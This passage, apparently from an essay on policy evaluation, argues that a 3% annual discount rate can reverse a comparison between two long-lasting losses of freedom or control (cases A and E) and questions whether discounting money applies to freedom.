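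Discounting can reverse this result. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the total loss in case A is finite, however long it lasts. Case A is then worse than case E only if *w* is above about 0.011, so every weight in the agreed range makes E worse. Many economists discount future money because later generations will probably be richer, but that reason does not obviously apply to their freedom. A government that used its ordinary discount rate could decide the comparison without discussing what control is worth.
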